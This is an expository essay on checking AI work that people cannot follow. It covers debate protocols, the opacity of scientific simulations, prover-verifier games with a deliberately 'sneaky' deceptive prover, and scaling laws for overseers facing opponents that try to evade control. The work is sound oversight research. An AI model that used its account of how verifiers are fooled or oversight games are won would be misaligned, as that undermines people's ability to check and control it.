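*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does not need unlimited computing power. The honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. Unlike the simple halving game, the method also works for systems that make random choices.

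This repair requires the debaters to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then read all of it and point to the flaw. A machine can easily read 1,048,576 steps, but reading 2¹⁰⁰ steps at a billion per second would take it about 40 trillion years. So the repair works when a complete argument in human terms is too long for a person to read but short enough for the AI systems.

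*Prover-estimator debate* tries to avoid writing everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to be honest about his uncertainty:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, including how their truth might be connected.
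3. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

In the last round, Alice's payoff is

a × (t − p)

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise, and a is +1 if Alice bet "too low" or −1 if she bet "too high". She can also decline to bet. Earlier rounds compare Bob's estimate with what his own estimates one level down imply, so he pays for being inconsistent.

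Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that they are not all true. If Alice picks one at random and bets "too low", her average payoff is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

Alice gains nothing from hiding the flaw, even though Bob never finds it. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates, she wins 0.1 every time.

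But suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 subclaims. Bob can reject the whole argument by falsely insisting that exactly one subclaim is wrong, while giving each a 99.9% chance of being true and losing only 0.001 on a bet. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from those answers has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

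In a chain of reasoning that needs all q of its subclaims to hold, ρ equals q. It can be much lower when a claim rests on pooled evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. For the claim that most studies support the drug, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

This difference determines how many debates developers need before training gets a useful signal. For an argument with d levels, the number is roughly ρᵈ. With ten subclaims at each of six levels, an argument has a million final steps. If the argument is a strict chain, ρᵈ is also a million, so the protocol saves nothing. If ρ is 4 at every level, ρᵈ is 4,096. Prover-estimator debate is therefore more promising for empirical questions than for mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument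 and debate for the rest.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. Bob can beat a bad argument on average even if neither this condition nor stability holds. But when they fail, the protocol tends to err on the side of safety by rejecting correct work whose argument doesn't meet them.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it does not ensure the right verdict in every debate. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but its construction is impractical because it needs access to the correct answers, so training would have to find him some other way. A July 2026 revision repaired the main theorem by correcting an error in how the original paper defined stability.

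### Fallible judges and informal questions

All of these debate results depend in some way on a final human judgement, and people make mistakes. If a judge gets one step in 1,000 wrong, an honest argument with 1,048,576 steps contains about 1,000 steps that would fool the judge, and a dishonest opponent needs to find only one of them. A judge who is accurate on random questions can therefore still be unreliable when an adversary chooses the question.

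A majority vote among several people would reduce careless mistakes but would not correct a bias they all share. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question, and researchers have since run debate experiments with both human and AI judges.

Some questions also lack the structure that the theorems need. A computation has definite steps, but deciding whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects may depend on weighing many considerations together. Alice could summarise her weighing and let Bob challenge any part of it. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about the general case. They also expect sophisticated arguments to rely on concepts and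 methods of reasoning that the judge does not understand. Debate can still work if the judge can apply a concept by following fixed rules, but if nobody can write down the rules, there may be no final step for the judge to check.

Even a perfect judge can decide a debate without understanding the subject. Someone who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can still check this inference: X is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so X is unique. The check doesn't depend on what the terms mean. A judge who settles a dispute over a thousand-page proof this way learns which debater was right about one line.

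## How science has lived with computations no one can follow

Scientists relied on calculations they could not follow long before AI systems wrote proofs. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, traces this reliance to the mid-1940s, when researchers first used electronic computers to run Monte Carlo methods, which estimate answers from many random trials. The decades since offer some evidence about what scientists can do instead of following a calculation, and when that fails.

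### What makes a computation opaque

Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element that matters to justifying its result. The process is *essentially epistemically opaque* if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all those elements, however much they study it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, distinguish two reasons a person may be unable to follow a computation. The person may be unable to see the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them as it goes, or may have a full record but no time to check it. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". But if a machine performs a billion steps in a second, a person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to check them all.

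Because the definition requires knowledge of *every* relevant element, almost any large computation counts as opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. The definition also allows for an opaque computation whose result people can check. For example, people can see whether it rained as forecast even though nobody can follow the computation behind the forecast.

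Humphreys thought that simulation would "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers had always treated knowledge as something that people produce and judge with human abilities. In a large scientific collaboration, no one person understands all of the work, but the members can divide it among themselves. With most simulations, no group could reproduce or understand the computation in practice, however they divided it. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the *anthropocentric predicament*.

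The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied that simulation raises few new philosophical problems. They argued that researchers use computers because they can't solve certain equations by hand, and that a new technique for solving them would not change how the equations relate to the world. Humphreys answered that such a technique would still matter because it would remove the opacity. A computation that is opaque today can therefore become easy to follow if somebody finds better mathematics, so keeping work legible doesn't necessarily get harder over time.

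### Why nobody can test a climate model part by part

A climate model combines smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that when a climate model goes wrong, tracing the error to a particular part is extremely difficult or even impossible. This is a form of *confirmation holism*, the idea that observations test a theory or model only as a whole.

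Climate models are hard to follow because of how their code grew. When modellers add a component, they adjust the rest to accommodate it. Many of these adjustments are *kludges*, which Creel describes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* as local fixes with no theoretical motivation. A kludge gets the model running, but nobody can say which feature of the climate it represents.

Suppose a climate model's cloud module makes the simulated planet 1°C too cold and its ocean module makes it 1°C too warm. The errors cancel, so the full model matches the measured temperature. If a researcher then corrects the cloud module, the match gets worse, and the researcher would naturally suspect the new code even though it is correct. Researchers can't work out the sizes of two errors from one temperature, and a real model may contain many more.

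O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, is more optimistic, because climate scientists do diagnose errors. He suggests that they have a working knowledge of their models that they can't fully put into words, and recommends that they compile a repertoire of known errors. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing High ECS Models* discusses several recent models whose ECS values fell outside the consensus range, for reasons that were hard to work out. Scientists can therefore diagnose errors at least sometimes, but they need expertise that a newcomer can't get by reading the code.

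Better engineering solves part of the problem. The philosopher Julian Newman argues that well-designed software is not opaque, because its modular structure helps people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that modules introduce their own opacity by hiding details from the people who use them.

People wrote today's climate models, which can run to several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*). So work can become harder to follow because it grows and accumulates fixes, even without a superhuman author. A capability gap between AI and human experts would add to that problem.

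### Trust from a method's record

Durán and Formanek accept that people can't follow most simulations and ask what else could justify trusting them. Their answer is *computational reliabilism*, on which a researcher has good reason to believe a result if it came from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program solves its mathematical model correctly. Validation establishes that the model represents the world well enough for its intended use.
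- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers examine whether differently built models give the same result.
- *A history of successes and failures* with the techniques that went into the simulation.
- *Expert knowledge*, including experts' sense of which assumptions and results are plausible.

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both. In the regional model, it infected 5–10% more of the population, which the model's developers traced to its simpler assumptions about who meets whom. The agreement is a reason to trust the timing more than the total number of infections, which depends on those assumptions.

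Humphreys later objected that a few terrible errors can destroy trust in a method even if they barely change its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself. The software had tried to store a horizontal velocity that was too large for its 16-bit format. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, which flew differently.

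Durán replies by asking why the error happened. If it was a random glitch, it should not recur when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, and the method can still be considered reliable. If it does recur, some of the evidence for the method's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Ariane 5's engineers, for instance, lacked evidence that the software could handle the new rocket's velocities. This is a sensible way to repair a method, but it works best when the first serious error is survivable.

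A track record has the same statistical limit as random checks of an argument. After n successes in a row on independent cases, a user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with that confidence takes about 30,000 successes in a row, all under conditions like the ones the system will face next.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends on who is reading the output. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. They also fault computational reliabilism for not saying how reliable a process must be, which should depend on the moral stakes. Durán now counts the social setting in which people use an algorithm as part of the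 process. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certification for users who can't judge the evidence themselves. Certification would spare each user that work, but somebody would still have to pay the certifiers and keep their knowledge current.

### Partial transparency

Creel thinks philosophers gave up on looking inside too early. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which the five-line sorting program from the start can illustrate:

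- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Here, it sorts four numbers by comparing pairs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out, including why the last line has to order the middle two numbers.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Somebody investigating a hardware fault needs run transparency, while a physicist who wants to explain a result may need functional transparency. Creel shows why this matters with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists have considered using neural networks to choose which collisions to keep, even though nobody could explain the networks' choices. Errors would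 be hard to notice because the discarded collisions are not saved.

Humphreys argued in 2004 that science must stop insisting on transparency, because useful computations have to run faster than people can follow. Creel replies that people don't need to follow a computation in real time, because they can examine it afterwards. She is right about speed, but the 32-year reading job remains. Readers can avoid it only if they know which small part to examine, or if a short description of the algorithm exists.

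Durán raises a different objection in his later work on computational reliabilism. He argues that transparency can justify a result only through what people can show about the algorithm itself. For example, a perfectly transparent climate program can still rest on a false theory of the climate.

### The link to evidence

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. In her view, the model's opacity matters much less.

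Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The rule is simple enough to run by hand, so opacity is not an obstacle to understanding it. Yet at first the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. Nobody had evidence that such preferences drove real people's moves, and when researchers tested this years later, they found only limited support. People can also learn from the model without knowing which coins moved or which programming language a simulation of it uses.

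The example is less helpful for neural networks because the rule is often unknown, whereas Schelling's readers know the rule even though they don't know the individual moves. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) challenges the comparison with toy models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe patterns without giving the mechanism behind them. If that is right, more evidence of accurate predictions would support trusting them but wouldn't explain why they hold.

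Sullivan's position partly accommodates this objection. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that when errors would do more harm, people need both stronger outside validation and more transparency about the model. That is reasonable, and it makes opacity a greater drawback, even on her view, as systems take on more consequential work.

### Weather forecasts and climate projections

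Traditional weather forecasting uses equations from physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Learned systems instead find patterns in past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather, and in 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own learned system, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based one.

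Forecasters can use such systems without following their calculations because they soon learn whether the predictions were right. Every day they can compare thousands of predictions with measurements and see which system did better. In terms of the four-part cost, they need little explanation or reading time, and they can measure the errors directly.

Opacity is a bigger problem for rare events. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the European physics-based model still beat leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A record is by definition outside what the location has seen before, so there are few past cases for training a model or testing it. As with Ariane 5, a good average can coexist with poor performance where the damage is greatest.

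Researchers can't check a climate model's projection for 2100 against the actual climate until then. They can test the model on past climates, but a good match is weaker evidence if they adjusted the model to fit those data. The past century also doesn't include the carbon dioxide levels that the projection assumes. Durán and Formanek accept that scarce data make validation difficult in climate science, so trust rests largely on expert knowledge.

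Some of that knowledge is simple enough to check by hand. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 3.9 extra watts per square metre, and the planet radiates about 3.2 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. It therefore has to warm by about

3.9 / 3.2 ≈ 1.2°C

to restore the balance, if nothing else changes. But other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, ice melts and clouds shift, which is why the usual best estimate is about 3°C. The large models are needed for that difference. A reader who can't follow them can still understand why there should be warming, and knows which part of the answer depends on the opaque calculation.

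Researchers also compare many climate models because, as Jebeile and Crucifix note, projections should not rely on a single one. Agreement between models is reassuring to the extent that they would make different mistakes, since models that share a wrong assumption, such as one about clouds, can all be wrong together.

### How feedback changes the direction of the cost

The comparison suggests that the cost of relying on opaque work depends on how soon and how cheaply people can observe the outcome, as well as on how capable the system is. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p successes. If each outcome takes time τ to arrive and k independent cases run at once, the wait is roughly

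3τ / (p × k)

For p = 1%, that takes 300 days at one independent case a day, or 9,000 years for 30-year projections tested one after another. Drugs and software can be tested on many cases in parallel, but we have only one Earth on which to test the projections.

Greater capability can make a system easier or harder to check by its record. A stronger system might find a quick laboratory test for something that used to take years to observe, which lowers τ, but it might also take on longer projects, which raises τ. If it makes half as many errors, confirming the improvement takes about twice as many cases. Frequent upgrades also make checking harder, because one version's record may not apply to the next. Developers can run the new version on old cases, as weather researchers do, but this works only where reliable old cases exist and the system has not already learned the answers.

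So both views of legibility can be right in different fields. Where a good track record can't replace knowledge of the mechanism, the difficulty of keeping AI work legible depends on whether people can still acquire that knowledge. Proofs that software can check are a special case, because checking them doesn't require waiting for real-world results.

### When the machine also does the theorising

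For most of this history, people could not follow the computation between the model they had chosen and the output they received. They still chose the question, wrote the equations and knew roughly what a wrong answer would look like. Humphreys called this the *hybrid scenario* and set aside the *automated scenario*, in which machines do all of the science.

Several of Durán and Formanek's grounds for trusting a computation are weaker when the system also invents the theory. Verification compares a program with a mathematical model, so it does little for people who can't judge the model. Experts may be unable to tell what is plausible in a theory built on unfamiliar concepts. Robustness analysis is much less informative if one AI system wrote all the models being compared, since it may have made the same mistake in each. Validation against the world still works, as long as people can recognise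 the predicted outcome and the system did not choose only tests that it would pass.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that science done entirely by humans is uncertain too, because generalising from evidence always risks error. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty from machines. But human scientists can usually ask one another why they expect a theory to hold in new conditions, and people who only feel they understand an AI's explanation may ask the wrong questions.

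The historical record is also skewed toward opaque methods that people could test, because those tend to survive. Their success in weather forecasting is therefore a poor guide to fields without such tests. The cases that philosophers discuss show that science can make progress with computations nobody can follow, but they rarely include the hours people spent understanding each generation of models, so we can't use them to measure how fast that effort grew.

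## Experiments that measure the accuracy lost to legible answers

There are few records of what legibility cost in the history of computational science, but AI developers can measure one part of that cost directly. They train one version of a model only to give correct answers and another to give correct answers that a weaker reader can check, then compare their accuracy. The difference is the legibility tax, P in the four-part cost.

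The idea goes back to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a blog post about the extra costs of making AI systems behave as intended. If the original model scores Z on a task and the better-behaved one scores Z′, Leike calls the loss a *performance tax*. He suggests measuring it by the extra computing the second model needs to get back to Z. If it needs T% more per answer, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The post does not use the phrase "legibility tax", but Kirchner and colleagues, who include Leike, cited the post in 2024 when they used the phrase for lost accuracy.

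### A game between a prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, using a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is told to be either *helpful*, writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, as completeness requires, or *sneaky*, writing incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which tests soundness.

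Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises both roles against that verifier. In the main experiment, this continues until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then restart from their original state, so only the data carries over.

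A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore tends to fail in the next. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers could be any function, the game would have a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. This guarantee does not extend to real networks. The verifier also reads a single solution and cannot ask questions, unlike the verifier in an interactive proof.

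The reward shows where lost accuracy can come from. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, with these invented scores:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Correct? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | yes | +2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | no | −1 | −1 |

A solution with an above-average score receives that score as its reward if it suits the prover's role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. Every other solution receives −1. Solution C is correct, but the verifier gives it a low score, so a helpful prover gets no more reward for C than for the wrong solution D. Over many problems, the prover learns to avoid methods that the verifier can't follow, even when they work.

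Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier recognise a style instead of looking for errors. With the reward in the table, a very small model told the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

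### What human judges made of the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tested legibility to people by asking 75 contractors whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each one and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing.

The researchers first trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its solutions got longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the prover still reached correct answers. The contractors checking the solutions got slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less heavily optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that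 the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

The prover-verifier game avoided this. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had on the model's solutions before training. But OpenAI reports that the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness, a difference of 20 percentage points.

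Some of those 20 points may not be due to legibility. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was also learning to be sneaky. The prover also had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues therefore say their estimate may be too pessimistic.

The time limit also complicates the human results, because a long solution is harder to judge in 45 seconds even if every line is clear. The limit therefore turned some of the reading effort (R) into missed errors (L), and the contractors might have caught more with ten minutes per solution.

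The game also trains a "sneaky prover" to deceive. GPT-4 judged that this prover's later solutions were sounder on average but still contained at least one clear flaw. People seemed to find those flaws harder to spot, but the evidence comes from a pilot with ten contractors that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain why they did worse in later rounds. The same pilot tested a game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. That version made the verifier somewhat harder to fool but did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy, so work can become easier for a small model to check without becoming more legible to a person.

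### What happened when the verifier was smaller or larger

Kirchner and colleagues used small verifiers partly so that they could vary the capability gap, which they measured by the amount of computation used to pretrain each model. This part of their work is the closest to the question of whether legibility sacrifices more accuracy as AI surpasses human experts.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
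|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; a weak prover with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The prover improved and the verifier became harder to fool |
| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility; the verifier did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about a father's age discussed defining "useful concepts" at length and then answered 385 dollars, when the correct answer was 45 years. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak may be unable to check anything. If the verifier is as large as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes because the two are very similar.

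The pattern of training stayed largely the same across the working range, even though the ratio of prover to verifier compute changed by a factor of about 16. Legibility did break down with the smallest verifier, where the gap was widest. That failure seems to support the view that legibility requires more sacrifice as the gap grows, but the results across the working range weaken that support. The amount of training did grow with the gap. None of the researchers' test attacks succeeded after the initial round against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute, but some attacks on a verifier with 1/1,000 kept succeeding until round four.

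I would not draw strong conclusions from either end of the table. Kirchner and colleagues tuned an important training setting only for the 1/1,000 verifier and reused it for the other sizes, so they can't rule out that better settings would have prevented the failures. The human judgements of the equal-size case come from the flawed pilot.

The researchers also widened the gap between prover and verifier by shrinking the verifier, whereas the gap between AI systems and people will widen because AI systems grow while people stay roughly the same. If the smallest verifier failed because it could not follow school arithmetic, it would have failed with any prover. That would show only that a reader needs some minimum competence, which is compatible with both views. To separate this explanation from the effect of a widening gap, researchers would need to test a verifier of fixed size with a series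 of stronger provers.

### Separating the solver from the translator

One way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to let one model solve the problem without having to be legible, then have a second model write up the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee tried it. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correctness. A translator then took the problem and the solver's working and rewrote the solution for a verifier based on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it was shown the correct answer as well and had to argue for a different one.

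| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator cost the system about one problem in 1,024. Its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that a system can explain an answer in a new form without losing it. It is weaker evidence that translation removes a 35-point tax, because the prover in the ordinary game had to write a legible solution straight away, while the translator started from the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover's lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax. They also changed several details of the original game and stopped it at round four, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, while the translator had eight rounds.

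The solver and the translator each write a full text, so if the two are equally long, the system writes roughly twice as much per answer. That is close to a 100% tax by Leike's measure, although accuracy barely changes. The tax has shifted from lost performance (P) to producing the explanation (E). This may be a good trade, since a developer could translate only the answers that somebody wants to check.

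Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so their results do not establish that anyone would find them easier to judge. In one discouraging sample, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the helpful translation gives the daily figures, 42 and 126, and the answer, 168, but leaves out the addition, which the solver's own working included. The sneaky translation gives the same daily figures and the answer 126. The explanations are equally good up to the last line, so a reader has to finish the problem to know which to believe. That is easy here, but an explanation of a research proof would fail in its purpose if it left out the decisive step.

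The solver is also wrong on 43% of the problems. In those cases, a translator that keeps the solver's answer must write a clear argument for a false conclusion, so Kim and Lee's proof treats this as another attempt to trick the verifier. The outcome then depends on the verifier. Theirs had fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than the solver but belonged to a newer family of models, so it was not necessarily worse at mathematics. In a preliminary trial, an even smaller verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, brought little visible improvement in legibility. This fits the suggestion that a verifier needs a minimum of competence, whatever the gap between it and the solver.

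### A checkable answer can misreport its origin

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker condition than describing how the solver reached that answer. In the library problem, a solver might notice that the total is four times the first day's lending and calculate 4 × 42 = 168. A translator could write 42 + 126 = 168 instead. This solution is correct, easy to check, and would earn full marks in the game, but the solver never did that addition. The translator could also write the same solution for a solver that reached 168 through two errors that cancelled out.

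This is harmless to someone who only needs the total. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility without regard to how the prover reasoned, and they argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. But someone deciding whether to trust the solver on the next problem needs to know about the two errors.

One advantage of using a separate translator is that it leaves the model's original reasoning unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's chain of thought to please a reader could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers can also inspect the original reasoning, though keeping it readable may have its own drawback, sometimes called the monitorability tax.

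### A smaller tax on harder problems

Later work has moved beyond school mathematics. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used logic puzzles, murder mysteries and other reasoning tests. Their two starting models scored only 27% and 31% on the hardest of these tests. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of its length, and passed each fragment to three other models, called listeners. The first model earned a reward whenever a listener continued the reasoning to the same answer.

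Training only for this kind of followability lowered average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in Qwen3 and 2.2 in Phi-4, compared with the untrained versions. Adding a reward for correct answers did not help, because the two rewards interfered with each other and progress on correctness stalled. A separate round of training on the final answers alone did work. The resulting models were 1.8 and 1.5 points more accurate than the untrained ones, and a rating model scored their reasoning as slightly clearer.

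Although the models trained for legibility beat the untrained model, the accuracy lost to legibility should be measured against training for correctness alone. Averaged over the four tests, the correctness-only versions were about 1 point ahead for Qwen3 and 1.5 points for Phi-4. That is a small loss on fairly hard problems, and unlike a translator, the method adds no second model at the time of use. As in Kim and Lee's work, the loss was much smaller once Sivakumaran and colleagues stopped using a single reward for both goals.

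But the listeners were about as capable as the model they followed, and no person judged the reasoning. The result shows that a model can write for its equals with little loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose writing for a much weaker reader. Writing for weaker readers may be harder, because across the 12 released models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less, although the correlation was weak (−0.39).

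### Problems that people could already solve

The contractors who judged the grade-school solutions could have solved the problems with more time. The 45-second limit served as a proxy for a capability gap, but it could not reproduce the obstacle that worries Carter, because the judges already understood the concepts used in school arithmetic.

The training methods also require researchers to mark solutions as correct or incorrect so that verifiers can learn from them. For work beyond the best experts, there may be nobody who can do this. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on problems without them, but they could not test this because they trained on only one set of problems.

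Even a long series of such experiments could mislead, because on any fixed test the legibility tax must shrink as both versions of a model approach 100% accuracy. The tax on school mathematics could fall from 20 points to zero within a few generations of models while the tax on new research grew. To measure how the tax changes as models improve, researchers would have to give each generation problems near the limit of its ability while keeping the human readers the same.

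## Experiments that widen the gap between checker and checked

The cost of legibility includes both lost accuracy and the harm from errors that checkers miss. Several research groups in *scalable oversight*, the study of how weaker judges can evaluate the work of stronger systems, have measured whether checkers miss more errors when the systems they check are stronger.

### Rating overseers like chess players

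Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used 14 language models to play games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Models played both roles. The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

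Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers. They proposed a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. Above it, skill at the game rises in a straight line. The curve flattens once there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe.

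The effect of a wider gap depends on where the opponent is on its curve. Suppose an overseer has a general rating of 1,200 and a game rating of 1,000, and an opponent with the same general rating has a game rating of 950. The table uses invented numbers for three possible curves and gives the overseer's chance of winning as the opponent gets stronger.

| Opponent's general rating | Game skill stays flat | Game skill rises half a point per general point | Same rise, but flat after 1,400 |
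|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 1,400 | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 57% | 30% | 43% |

In the last row, the same 400-point gap leaves the overseer with anything from a 30% to a 57% chance.

The debate results matched the first column. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This pattern favors the keeping-pace view, but the estimated success rate does not. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, and a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. In their three other games, where the opponent tries to hide something or escape control, the estimates are between 9% and 14%. All four numbers are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377.

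People can oversee a much stronger system through a chain, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold. Suppose the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer, and each general point adds one point to both sides' game ratings. If neither side has an advantage when the two systems are equally capable, a direct check works 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each link holds 24% of the time, but both hold only 6% of the time. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system, a direct check works 50% of the time and a two-link chain works 58% of the time. So a chain helps only if overseeing is sufficiently easier than evading oversight. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of links.

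These calculations treat the links as independent, although a flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer unreliable. Even if oversight succeeded at every link, the chain would not make the last system's work easier for people to follow.

### Missing a text and missing a skill

A judge can be at a disadvantage because they lack information or because they lack skill. Someone who hasn't read a story can still check a quotation that settles a question about it, but someone who can't program may have all the code and still not know whether it works. Judging superhuman work is more like the second case, but many early debate experiments tested the first.

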